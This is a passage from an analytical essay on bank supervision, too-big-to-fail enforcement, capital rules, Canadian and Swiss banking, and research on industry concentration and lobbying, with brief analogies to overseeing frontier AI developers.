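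From 2010, after the crisis, a committee that included officials from Washington and several of the Fed's regional branches took charge of supervising the largest banks, so the team at one bank no longer had the final say. In November 2014 the Fed began a review of whether dissenting examiners could reach senior decision-makers. Bloomberg News reported that a separate plan to stop banks from winning over the examiners in their offices was dropped during Donald Trump's first presidency. Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, said in March 2026 that the Fed had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30 percent.

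### Does closer attention make banks safer?

These episodes show supervision going wrong, but they can't show how banks would have behaved with less of it. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by the New York Fed economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, estimates this. Each of the Fed's 12 districts has its own supervisors, and records of their hours showed that the largest banks in a district got extra attention. A bank of a given size can rank near the top in one district and much lower in another, so the paper compares top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts and got less attention.

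The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had steadier earnings and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is good evidence that supervision has an effect, because the difference in attention came largely from a bank's location, not its riskiness. The evidence is weaker for the very largest banks, such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. A bank with trillions of dollars in assets has no close match that ranks sixth in another district, so the method can't easily test whether more examiners would make it safer.

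Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend used the same kind of time records in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2022). They found that a bank ten times bigger needs much less than ten times as many supervisory hours, which supports the first section's case for having few firms, at least for banks. They also found that the Fed's shift of supervisors toward the largest banks after 2008 raised average risk across all banks, because the banks left with less attention became riskier.

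Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $200 billion in assets, far less than the largest banks. The Fed's own review, led by Barr, found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The SEC had made the same mistake at Bear Stearns, but Bear Stearns could opt out of supervision and Silicon Valley Bank could not.

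### Too big to punish

A firm is too big to fail when its collapse or punishment would do so much damage that the government avoids either one. The term usually refers to rescues, but the same concern also affects prosecutors. In 2002 the Justice Department indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five big accounting firms, for destroying documents about its client Enron. Andersen's clients left, the firm effectively closed, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

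That year prosecutors had a strong case against another of the big firms, KPMG, which had sold tax shelters that gave wealthy clients billions of dollars in false losses. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and paid $456 million. Instead of indicting it, the government used a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge and drop it later if the firm keeps its promises. An indictment might have left three firms to audit nearly every large American company, and some of those companies could not have used all three because of conflicts of interest. Andersen's punishment had made the industry more concentrated, which made it harder to punish KPMG.

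KPMG's misconduct continued. Between 2015 and 2017 it hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, and some of its partners used leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, partly for this. Prosecutors charged several of the people involved but again did not indict the firm.

The best-known case is HSBC, a British bank. In December 2012 it admitted that weak controls had let drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, launder at least $881 million through its American business. It also admitted breaking sanctions against countries such as Iran. American bank examiners had cited it for dozens of money-laundering problems over several years without taking formal action. HSBC paid $1.9 billion, roughly five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and got a deferred prosecution agreement.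 Lanny Breuer, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that a criminal charge would almost certainly have made the bank lose its American license and destabilized the banking system.

In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some banks were so large that they had become difficult to prosecute, because a charge might hurt the national or even the world economy. Two months later he told the House that people had misunderstood him and that no bank was too big to prosecute. In 2016, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published internal records showing that the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecuting HSBC but their superiors had declined. British officials had also warned the American government about the effect of a prosecution on financial stability.

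Defenders of the settlement can reasonably say that an indictment would have harmed thousands of employees, depositors and borrowers who had done nothing wrong. Prosecutors could have avoided this by charging the individuals responsible, but they charged nobody at HSBC over the laundering. They had charged partners at KPMG even though the firm itself got a lenient deal, so such a deal does not have to protect a firm's managers.

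Later cases weaken the idea that giant banks are immune from conviction. In 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade taxes and BNP Paribas to breaking sanctions. In 2015 Citigroup and JPMorgan's parent companies pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate currency prices. All four kept operating, because prosecutors asked regulators beforehand whether they would let the banks keep their licenses. Removing the most frightening consequence of conviction let the government convict large banks, which is better than nothing, but it also made a conviction more like a large fine.

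### Lobbying and risky loans

*A Fistful of Dollars*, by the International Monetary Fund economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel, matched federal lobbying records with mortgage data from 2000 to 2007 to examine whether banks' political activity was linked to the crisis. Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, sold a faster-growing share of their loans to investors, and expanded their lending faster. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on payments in places where these lenders had grown fastest. Lobbying lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money, and their share prices rose more than other lenders' when the government announced the bailout.

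Igan, Mishra and Tressel could not run an experiment, so other explanations are possible. Lenders may have lobbied because they expected a rescue and wanted to keep taking risks until it came, or their managers may have believed that house prices would keep rising and that stricter rules were a mistake. In either case, Congress and the regulators heard most from the lenders whose loans turned out worst.

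### The fight over bank capital

After 2008 the clearest remedy for too big to fail was to make large banks hold more capital. Regulators from many countries agreed on common minimums, known as Basel III after the Swiss city where they meet, and finished the last part in 2017. American regulators proposed their version, which the industry called the "Basel III endgame", in July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It would have raised required capital by 16 percent across the affected banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and by 19 percent for the largest, according to Banking Dive.

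The banks fought the rule in public. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, ran television advertisements, some during football games, warning that the rule would make mortgages and small-business loans more expensive. The heads of eight big banks criticized it before the Senate in December 2023, and the industry prepared to sue. Housing and civil rights groups, which weren't trying to protect bank profits, also objected that the rule would raise capital charges on some mortgages with small down payments. Supporters had a harder case to make because the benefit of higher capital, preventing a crisis, is difficult to see.

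In September 2024 Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, announced a revised plan that would have raised the largest banks' requirements by 9 percent. The three agencies that had to approve the plan never issued it. After Trump returned to office, Barr gave up the supervision post but stayed on the board. His successor was Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal. Bowman's director of supervision, Randall Guynn, may know the rules better than almost anyone, having learned them over decades at a law firm that advises the largest banks.

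On March 19, 2026, the agencies proposed to lower the requirements instead. Fed staff estimated that the proposals would cut the largest banks' requirement by 2.4 percent, or 4.8 percent together with planned changes to the annual stress tests, in which the Fed estimates each bank's losses in an imaginary recession (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Open Board Meeting*, 2026). For a bank that had to hold $100 billion, the 2023 plan would have raised the requirement to about $119 billion and the 2024 plan to $109 billion, while the 2026 plan, including the stress test changes, would lower it to about $95 billion. The comparison is rough because the starting points differ a little from year to year.

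The Fed's board voted six to one for the proposal, with Barr against. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2026), he put the total capital cut for the eight giant banks at 6 percent, or $60 billion, including the effect of a leverage rule that the Fed had loosened in November 2025. He counted more than 20 places where the proposal was materially weaker than the international standard.

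One of them concerns the banks' own risk models. Basel III lets a bank use its models to work out the capital it needs for trading, but the result can't fall below a floor based on a standard formula. The floor protects supervisors who can't check every assumption in a bank's model. The American proposal drops the floor and uses the standard formula as a ceiling, so a bank's requirement is the lower of the two results.

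Another dispute is over the kind of borrowing that brought down Bear Stearns. The extra capital that the eight banks must hold depends partly on how much they borrow for short periods from other financial firms, which can stop lending overnight. In 2015 the Fed meant this borrowing to count for 20 percent of the score used to set the extra capital, but it has come to count for about 30 percent, and the proposal would bring it back to 20. Staff said this restored the original intention and that such borrowing had stayed at around a fifth of the banks' total assets. Barr measured it against risk-weighted assets and found that it had risen from about 30 to 40 percent between 2016 and 2024. Both figures can be correct because they use different measures of assets. Barr argued that if the banks use more of this funding than regulators expected, the risk is larger than they thought and the rule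 shouldn't be weakened. When another governor asked whether lenders had become more likely to withdraw this funding in a crisis, staff said their analysis had not covered that.

Supporters of the cuts also have serious arguments. Bowman said that overly strict rules had pushed lending toward less regulated firms. Staff said that the requirements would remain at least as strict as before the pandemic and within the range that academic studies consider best, and they expected the risk of bank failures to rise by an "immaterial amount". The cuts are also proportionally larger for small banks, at 7.8 percent, than for the largest banks, which one would not expect if the largest banks had simply written the rules for themselves. Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* (2026), however, argues that the proposals would substantially weaken the protection against a failure of the largest banks.

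Lobbying by eight banks only partly explains this outcome. The 2023 plan had already shrunk by half under Barr, who wanted higher capital requirements, and it might have survived in some form if the 2024 election had gone the other way. But the banks could afford to keep fighting through three years and two administrations, and they were still lobbying for changes in June 2026, after policy had turned in their favor (The News International, *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes*, 2026).

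The rules may also affect how concentrated banking becomes. When the Fed loosened the leverage rule, Barr warned in a dissent (Federal Reserve, 2025) that lower requirements would let the largest banks expand at the expense of regional and community banks. He thought this concentration would harm both customers and financial stability in the United States. Concentration does not always lead to a crisis, though, since Canada's few large banks came through 2008 without a failure.

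The Fed finalized the stress-test changes on September 30, 2026, by another vote of six to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Bowman told Congress on December 1 that she expected the board to vote on the final capital rules before the end of the year.

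## Canada's large banks and the 2008 crisis

Six banks dominate Canadian banking: Royal Bank of Canada, Toronto-Dominion (TD), Scotiabank, Bank of Montreal, Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) and National Bank. None of them failed or took capital from the government in the 2008 financial crisis. The United States had about 8,500 banks and savings institutions before the crisis. More than 400 of them had failed by the end of 2011, and the US government put capital into more than 700.

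Canada is the best historical evidence that a few firms are easier to oversee than many, but its banks also had advantages that had little to do with their supervisor. Switzerland had two dominant banks and one supervisor, and it had to rescue both banks within 15 years.

### One supervisor for six banks

In a review from the late 2010s, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that seven institutions held 84.7 percent of the assets of all Canadian deposit-takers. One federal agency, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), supervises the soundness of every bank. Provinces supervise the credit unions, which include a large cooperative network in Quebec.

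Two small Alberta banks failed in 1985, the first Canadian bank failures since 1923, and Parliament created OSFI two years later. The large banks were then starting to buy the country's brokerages and investment banks, so OSFI supervised whole financial groups almost from the start. An OSFI official interviewed in GlobalCapital's *OSFI a rare beast* credited a mandate, in force since the mid-1990s, that focuses on solvency and leaves the agency no competing aims. OSFI also hired many people from outside government and had enough independence to make unpopular decisions.

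OSFI's staff rate the risks in each of a bank's main businesses, judge how well the bank's own risk managers and auditors control them, and spend most of their time where the controls look weak rather than trying to check everything. The official noted that OSFI employed far fewer people than the banks' own risk and audit departments. OSFI has also published the steps it will take if a bank deteriorates, from closer monitoring to seizing control.

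Before the crisis, OSFI expected banks to hold capital of at least 10 percent of their risk-weighted assets, compared with the international minimum of 8 percent under the Basel agreement. It also limited total assets to 20 times capital, or 23 times with permission. A bank at the limit of 20 could lose 5 percent of the value of its assets before it used up its capital, compared with about 3 percent at Bear Stearns. (The two figures are based on slightly different definitions of capital.) A limit on total assets is crude because it treats a government bond and a risky mortgage alike, but a supervisor can check it without understanding the bank's risk models. Thresholds of computing power for AI training are also crude but easy to check.

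American banks, by contrast, had some choice of supervisor. A bank's charter determined which of four federal agencies mainly supervised it, often alongside a state agency, and the bank could change its charter. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. That agency was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of its revenue. Examiners criticized Washington Mutual's lending for years but did not make the bank change. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with $307 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

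Canadian banks could not shop for a supervisor in this way. However, a country can have a single supervisor whether it has six banks or 6,000, so this was not strictly a benefit of concentration. Having a few very large banks and a single supervisor was also not enough by itself to prevent bailouts. Britain had both, with the Financial Services Authority as supervisor, and its government still had to take large stakes in two of the biggest banks, RBS and Lloyds.

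### How the six banks fared

Five of the six large banks made a profit in their 2008 fiscal year. CIBC lost C$2.1 billion, mainly because of its exposure to American subprime mortgages. It had already raised C$2.9 billion from investors in January to rebuild its capital. TD began to leave the riskiest credit products in 2005 because its chief executive, Ed Clark, thought them too complicated to manage safely. OSFI supervised both banks, so their managers' decisions probably account for most of the difference. OSFI can fairly claim that its capital rules helped CIBC survive, but it did not stop CIBC from taking the risk.

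Canada also had a crisis outside the big banks in August 2007, when about C$32 billion of asset-backed commercial paper stopped trading. This was short-term debt, backed by pools of loans and more complicated assets, that small financial firms had packaged and sold to pension funds, companies and ordinary savers. OSFI did not supervise most of the firms that packaged it. Its capital rules had also favored a type of backup credit line that a bank had to honor only if the whole market broke down. When trading stopped, most of the banks behind those lines refused to pay.

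The repair worked better than the supervision. Within days, a group of large investors and banks met in Montreal and agreed not to force a sale of the assets, and by January 2009 they had turned the debt into longer-term notes. A small group could reach that agreement quickly, but the original problem had grown in a part of the market that the supervisor wasn't monitoring. Open-weight AI models and their users are in a similar position.

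### Why Canada was stable before it had a supervisor

The economic historians Michael Bordo, Angela Redish and Hugh Rockoff point out that Canada had also avoided banking crises before 2008. In *Why Didn't Canada Have a Banking Crisis in 2008 (or in 1930, or 1907, or ...)?* they trace the difference between Canada and the United States to decisions from the early nineteenth century.

In Canada, governments chartered a small number of banks and let them open branches across the country. A bank that lent to both prairie farmers and Ontario factories could survive a bad harvest. In the United States, the states took the lead in chartering banks after President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the national bank in 1832. Many states restricted branches, so the country had thousands of small banks that depended on one town or one crop. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933,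 while no Canadian bank failed.

Small American banks could not finance large companies, so those companies turned to the securities markets. Investment banks, and later money market funds, grew up outside the banking system, with different regulators or little regulation. In Canada, the large banks absorbed most of the mortgage lenders and investment banks. By 2008, six banks did much of Canada's business of the kind that brought down Lehman Brothers, and OSFI supervised each of them as a whole group.

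In this account, concentration made Canada's banks safer by spreading their lending over the whole country, and it made oversight easier by putting risky business where one supervisor could see it. The long record suggests that easier oversight mattered less than diversified lending. Canada had no government bank inspector until 1925 and no OSFI until 1987, yet its largest banks had already come through several crises that ruined American banks. Frontier AI developers don't get an equivalent of the benefit from diversified lending, because having more customers in more industries makes a developer less likely to go bankrupt but doesn't make its models less likely to help someone attack a computer network.

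Even the absence of bank failures in the 1930s may make Canada's system look sounder than it was. Lawrence Kryzanowski and Gordon Roberts argued in 1993 that most of the large Canadian banks were insolvent at market prices for part of that decade, and survived because the government implicitly guaranteed them and let them keep operating. Other economists dispute this. If Kryzanowski and Roberts are right, having few banks made it easier for the government to protect them, but not necessarily to supervise them well.

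### Mortgages, deposits and public money

Several other explanations for how Canada's banks fared in 2008 have little to do with the number of banks. The most important is mortgage lending. Federal law requires insurance on bank mortgages above 80 percent of a home's value, and the main insurer is a government corporation. Subprime loans made up perhaps a twentieth of Canadian mortgages before the crisis, compared with about a fifth of new American ones. Canadian banks also kept more of their mortgages instead of selling them to investors, so they had more reason to care whether borrowers could repay.

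These rules could have worked with 8,000 lenders, though six big ones are easier for a government insurer to check. The rules were also looser than their later reputation suggests. In 2006 Ottawa let insurers cover mortgages with no down payment and 40 years to repay. It ended this in October 2008, before such loans had built up long enough to do much damage.

Canadian banks also had stable funding. Lev Ratnovski and Rocco Huang, in *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (2009), compared the largest commercial banks in rich countries and found that Canadian banks had not been exceptional in capital or liquid assets, but had got an unusually large share of their funding from deposits, which are less likely to disappear suddenly than loans from other financial firms. The IMF's *The Quality of Financial Supervision in Canada* also notes the banks' solid funding base, and it opens with the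 quotation "Regulation didn't save Canada's banks". Nationwide branch networks are good at collecting deposits, so concentration may have helped, but again through its effect on the banks and not on OSFI.

The banks also received a lot of public support, though none of it was capital. A government agency bought C$69 billion of insured mortgages from lenders, and the Bank of Canada's emergency lending peaked at about C$41 billion. Some Canadian banks also borrowed from the Federal Reserve. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, estimated that this support peaked at C$114 billion in March 2009. Bankers reply that the government already bore the risk on the mortgages it bought and made a profit on them. That is a fair objection to the word "bailout", but nobody knows how the six banks would have managed without the cash.

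Finally, Canadian banks faced limited competition. The law kept foreign rivals small for decades, and it prevents any single shareholder from controlling a large bank, so a cautious manager has little reason to fear a takeover. A bank with safe profits also has more to lose from taking large risks. But in December 1998 Finance Minister Paul Martin blocked two mergers that would have turned four of the largest banks into two, partly because the government would have had less room to deal with a bank in trouble. One of the mergers was between TD and CIBC, which was the weakest of the six large banks in 2008.

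Canada has been less successful at punishing its banks than at keeping them solvent. In May 2024 Canada's anti-money-laundering agency fined TD C$9.2 million for failures in Canada, the largest penalty the agency had imposed up to then. That October TD pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about US$3 billion. The two cases covered different conduct, and the American one was more serious, but C$9.2 million means little to a bank that earns billions of dollars a year.

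### Credit Suisse and the limits of seeing

Two banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, dominated Swiss banking, and one agency, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), had supervised them since 2009. The state had rescued UBS in 2008. In March 2023, after years of scandals and losses at Credit Suisse, customers withdrew money so fast that the bank was days from insolvency, and the authorities arranged for UBS to buy it.

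FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) describes closer supervision than Bear Stearns had. Between 2020 and 2022, the equivalent of about 58 full-time FINMA staff worked on Credit Suisse and UBS on average. Outside auditors and investigators spent about 67,000 hours a year on Credit Suisse alone, equal to another 37 people. One weakness was that the bank hired its own regular auditor, subject to FINMA's approval. The IMF had recommended that FINMA consider hiring such auditors directly.

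Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and recorded 382 points that the bank had to address, 113 of them high-risk or critical. It also raised the bank's capital requirements and restricted some of its business. None of this fixed the bank's management or restored its customers' confidence. Like Bear Stearns, Credit Suisse met its capital requirements until it collapsed.

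FINMA concluded that it had exhausted its legal powers. It could not impose fines or routinely publish its enforcement cases, and it had no system for holding named senior managers responsible for particular decisions. It could challenge a bank's strategy only by showing that the strategy created risks the bank had not adequately covered, for example with capital.

FINMA has an interest in blaming the law for its own failure. A Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) put most of the blame on the bank's managers, but it also criticized FINMA for relaxing capital requirements and for supervision that had too little effect. In 2017, FINMA had let the parent bank report a stronger capital position than it would otherwise have had. The powers FINMA said it lacked don't explain the contrast with Canada either, because OSFI's maximum fines were tiny for a large bank. The committee also found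 that the government and parliament had placed "too much importance" on the big banks' demands when they wrote the rules for banks too big to fail, according to International Business Times' *Credit Suisse was hit by a string of scandals*.

The rescue made Switzerland's problem more concentrated. FINMA had prepared a restructuring of Credit Suisse as an alternative, but the authorities judged a takeover faster and less risky. UBS ended up with assets worth about twice the country's annual output, and Switzerland no longer has a second large bank that could take over UBS.

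So far, UBS has not been able to write its own rules. The main dispute is over how much of the value of its foreign subsidiaries the parent bank must cover with shareholders' money. If it covers only part and borrows the rest, a loss abroad can quickly weaken the parent, as happened at Credit Suisse. The government wanted full coverage. According to FINMA (2026), reformers in Switzerland have recommended this twice since 2012.

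UBS and several business associations preferred a compromise of at least 50 percent, with the rest in bonds that a bank can write off in a crisis. On September 23, 2026, the upper house of parliament chose 90 percent by 29 votes to 16, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). For a subsidiary worth $10 billion, that means $9 billion of shareholders' money, compared with at least $5 billion under the compromise. The lower house's economic committee kept the 90 percent figure in November, according to *Lex UBS* (2026), a report on a Swiss financial news site.

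FINMA's own powers have changed more slowly. FINMA (2026) says it decided to seek new ones at the beginning of 2022, more than a year before Credit Suisse collapsed. The government did not publish draft rules until August 2026. The rules, described in the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), would let FINMA impose fines and intervene earlier, and would make named managers responsible for particular decisions at larger banks. Swiss politicians became willing to grant these powers only after a crisis, although a supervisor needs them beforehand.

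### Do concentrated banking systems have fewer crises?

Comparing two or three countries can't show whether concentration makes banking safer. The economists Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine tested this in a working paper, summarized in NBER's *Bank Concentration and Crises*, with data from 70 countries from 1980 to 1997. The version they published in 2006 used 69 countries. They measured concentration as the three largest banks' share of bank assets, and tested whether it predicted a systemic banking crisis after controlling for economic growth, inflation, regulation and similar differences.

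Banking crises were less common in concentrated systems. A rise of one standard deviation in concentration, a typical difference between countries, was associated with an annual chance of crisis about one percentage point lower, when the average was about 4 percent. Over 25 years, a drop from 4 to 3 percent a year would cut the chance of at least one crisis from 64 to 53 percent, a useful reduction that still leaves a crisis more likely than not.

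*Bank Concentration and Fragility*, a follow-up study by Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, examined why concentrated banking systems had fewer crises. It found some evidence that these systems had larger and better diversified banks, which fits Bordo, Redish and Rockoff's account of Canada, but little support for the explanation that they were easier to monitor. It also found that crises were more common where rules restricted competition, which counts against the idea that sheltering banks from rivals keeps them safe.

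The number of banks is only a rough stand-in for how easy they are to monitor, and the study did not measure what supervisors found out or made banks do. Countries with concentrated banking also differ from others in ways that are hard to control for. The data record only whether a crisis happened, so a collapse that cost a few percent of national income counts the same as one that ruined the country. They also end in 1997, before the 2008 crisis. In October 2008 Iceland's three main banks, with assets worth several times the country's annual output, collapsed within about a week. Among other countries with concentrated banking, Ireland, the Netherlands and Belgium needed large rescues, while Canada and Australia came through well.

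### Fewer hours per dollar

The evidence that supervising large banks takes less work per dollar is stronger. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend estimated from the Fed's time records how quickly hours grow with size. In New York Fed slides, their basic equation has hours rising with assets to the power of 0.62, so a bank with ten times the assets gets about 4.2 times the hours. Ten banks with $10 billion each would take about 2.4 times as many hours as one bank with $100 billion. (Their blog summary in Liberty Street Economics (2016) gives 62 percent more hours for a bank twice the size, but an exponent of 0.62 implies 54 percent.)

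Riskier banks also take more work to supervise. Supervisors rate banks from 1, the best, to 5, and a bank rated 3 gets nearly twice the hours of a bank of the same size rated 1, about as many as a top-rated bank almost three times as large. A merger that creates a very large, badly run bank could therefore use up much of the supervisory time it would otherwise save.

If AI developers were like banks, merging six equal developers into one would cut the supervision hours needed roughly in half. If each firm instead needed a fixed number of examiners, the cut would be five-sixths. The real figure could be quite different, since nobody has comparable records for AI developers.

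The estimates are also based on the hours the Fed chose to spend, which may differ from the hours the banks needed. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend try to separate the two in their full model and still find large economies of scale, but they have to infer the Fed's priorities from the same records. Hours also don't show whether a bank obeyed its supervisors, so by this measure Credit Suisse was one of the most closely supervised banks in Europe.

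## Concentration and political influence across industries

The telephone, opioid, drug and banking cases are well known partly because something went wrong in each, so they may not be typical. To learn whether concentrated industries are usually more politically active, researchers have to compare many industries, including those without well-known failures. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that lobby the US government to report their spending, and several studies have matched these reports with data on firms.

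### Lobbying after a merger

Mergers are useful for testing whether concentration affects political influence because they change an industry's concentration on a known date. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) first give a reason to expect more lobbying after a merger. Two rivals that would both gain from a tariff on imports lose part of that gain while they compete, because they undercut each other's prices. Once merged, they keep more of it, so they have more reason to lobby for the tariff.

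In their model, two competing firms earn a combined profit of 2x²/9 and a merged firm earns x²/4, where x is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of making one unit. A regulation that helps the firms increases x. For a small increase, profit rises at a rate of 4x/9 for the two rivals combined and x/2 for the merged firm. The merged firm gains an eighth more, so it has more reason to lobby for the regulation.

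Cowgill and colleagues tested whether mergers increase political spending, using data on about 15,000 companies, most of them publicly traded, from 1999 to 2017. They combined the merging companies' spending before the merger as well as after it, so that the total wouldn't rise merely because two budgets had become one. After the average merger, lobbying rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or roughly 15 to 35 percent, after allowing for revenue. It rose more when the companies were large or in the same industry. Trade associations also spent more. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and some of that increase could be due to chance.

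The main weakness is that firms choose when to merge. A surge of foreign competition, for example, might lead two companies to merge and also to hire lobbyists. As a check, the study used economy-wide waves of mergers to predict which firms would merge and when, and this method gave larger estimates. The study also found little sign that firms lobbied harder in the six months before a merger to get it approved. So mergers probably increase lobbying. The increase also tends to last, since firms that set up their own lobbying office kept lobbying in 87 percent of the later half-years. But even $360,000 a year is small compared with the more than $22 million Google spent in its peak year of the period.

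### Concentration or size?

McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, used nearly a million lobbying records from the same years and reached a different answer. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal firms score about 3,333. Sectors with higher scores did not spend a larger share of revenue on lobbying, and their lobbying was no more concentrated among a few firms than in other sectors.

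When a firm's revenue grew by 1 percent, its lobbying spending grew by about 0.7 percent, and the increase was nearly the same for the four largest firms in a sector as for the others. At that rate, a company whose revenue grew tenfold would spend about five times as much on lobbying, whether or not it had taken business from its rivals. AI developers that grow quickly will therefore probably lobby much more even if their market becomes more competitive.

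The two studies conflict less than they seem to. McCarty and Shahshahani compared very broad sectors. "Information", for instance, includes newspapers, telephone companies and software makers, so its score is a poor measure of whether three firms dominate any one product. They also lacked concentration figures for eight of the 20 sectors, including manufacturing, and had to apply figures from a census taken every five years to the years between. Cowgill and colleagues followed the same firms through a change in concentration, which is a better way to study a market with a few leaders. The broad comparison is still a useful warning against attributing all of big companies' political activity to concentration.

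Lobbying by technology companies can depend heavily on the individual firm. According to McCarty and Shahshahani, Google spent nothing on federal lobbying before 2003, but by 2011 it spent the most of six well-known technology companies. The Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation of Google that year. Apple often had the highest revenue of the six after 2010, but from 2012 it outspent only Twitter on lobbying. Economic Liberties, an anti-monopoly advocacy group, reported that internet, drug and oil companies lobbied more as their industries became more concentrated. Three industries are too few to separate the effect of concentration from that of growth or new regulation.

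More competition can also increase lobbying. In *Lobbying Behind the Frontier*, Bombardini, Cutinelli-Rendina and Trebbi found that American companies lobbied more when their industries faced pressure from Chinese imports, and that the increase came mostly from producers behind the technological frontier. A company that can't catch up by improving its product may find it cheaper to ask the government for help. An AI developer that is falling behind its competitors could do the same.

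### Lobbying alone or through an association

Concentration may affect how firms lobby more than how much they spend. Bombardini and Trebbi (2012), in *Competition and Political Organization*, compared lobbying on trade policy across American industries. Firms in competitive industries tended to lobby through a trade association, while firms in concentrated industries, especially those with distinctive products, tended to lobby individually. Bombardini and Trebbi argue that a firm with few rivals can raise its price if it wins protection for its own product. A firm with many rivals would lose customers by raising its price, so it does better to join the others in seeking a tariff on everything the industry makes.

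The finding covers only trade policy, where a firm can ask for something that applies to its product alone. Across the broader sectors that McCarty and Shahshahani studied, concentration was almost unrelated to trade associations' share of lobbying. But the big drug companies mostly pay for their own lobbying, which fits the pattern, and AI developers might do the same. If they do, officials would hear several companies' views instead of a single industry position, and the disagreements could be informative. But each company could also ask for an exemption or a definition that suits only itself, which outsiders are less likely to notice.

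### What lobbying buys

Huneeus and Kim (2018), in *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, asked whether lobbying makes firms bigger. Because big firms lobby more anyway, Huneeus and Kim looked for changes in lobbying that weren't caused by a firm's own growth. They used the distance between a company's headquarters and politicians' districts, since a nearby politician who joins an important committee becomes a more valuable contact without the company doing anything. They estimated that a 10 percent increase in lobbying raised revenue by 3 percent.

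The implied return on lobbying is very large. McCarty and Shahshahani put average lobbying at 0.02 percent of a sector's revenue, so a typical company with revenue of $10 billion would spend $2 million. Spending another $200,000 would bring in $300 million. If companies could rely on that return, they would surely spend far more on lobbying. The method probably overstates the effect of lobbying, because a powerful local politician can help a company win business even if it never hires another lobbyist. Lee and Lincoln's *Is Lobbying Valuable?* (2020) found that investors placed a lower value on firms that lobbied.

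Economists also disagree about whether lobbying harms the wider economy. In a later version of their model, Huneeus and Kim concluded that it does, by helping the wrong firms grow. *Lobbying, Trade, and Misallocation* (Choi 2021) presents a similar model in which the most productive firms lobby to escape taxes and rules that hold them back. In that case, US productivity would be 4 to 7 percent lower without lobbying, according to *Lobbying, Trade, and Endogenous Misallocation* (Malkov 2021), a commentary on Choi's work. Whether lobbying harms the economy depends on which firms the government burdened most to begin with.

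In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in politics when government decisions were worth so much. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) returned to his question in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Defense companies and people connected with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense contracts. Two-fifths of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, the type of fund through which a company's managers give to candidates. Only 4 percent of contributions from such committees came near the legal limit.

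Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most people give to politics much as they give to charity, not to get something in return. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress, and in about three-quarters of the estimates, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. In their own analysis of House votes from 1978 to 1994, members did not vote differently on business issues when their corporate contributions changed. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved the score for votes on those issues by more than 30 points out of 100.

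This is strong evidence against the idea that companies buy votes, but they don't always need to. The drug wholesalers' 2016 Act passed without a roll-call vote, so a study of this kind would have missed it. The analysis also leaves out lobbying, on which most politically active companies spend more than on contributions. And it predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which let companies spend unlimited amounts on independent political advertising.

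Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, spent four years following each of 98 randomly sampled issues on which people were lobbying the federal government. About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between those that succeeded and those that failed. The difficulty of changing existing policy, whoever is trying, mattered much more than resources.

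A random sample is an advantage over studies of famous fights, but all 98 issues already had somebody lobbying on them. A Cato Institute review notes the book's own point that money secures a place in the process, and that the concerns of poor people are mostly missing from the agenda. The bias toward existing policy also helps industries that want to remain unregulated, since they can often succeed by keeping things as they are. They lose this advantage when they need Congress to pass something, as AT&T did with the Bell bill.

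### Why spending is a poor measure of influence

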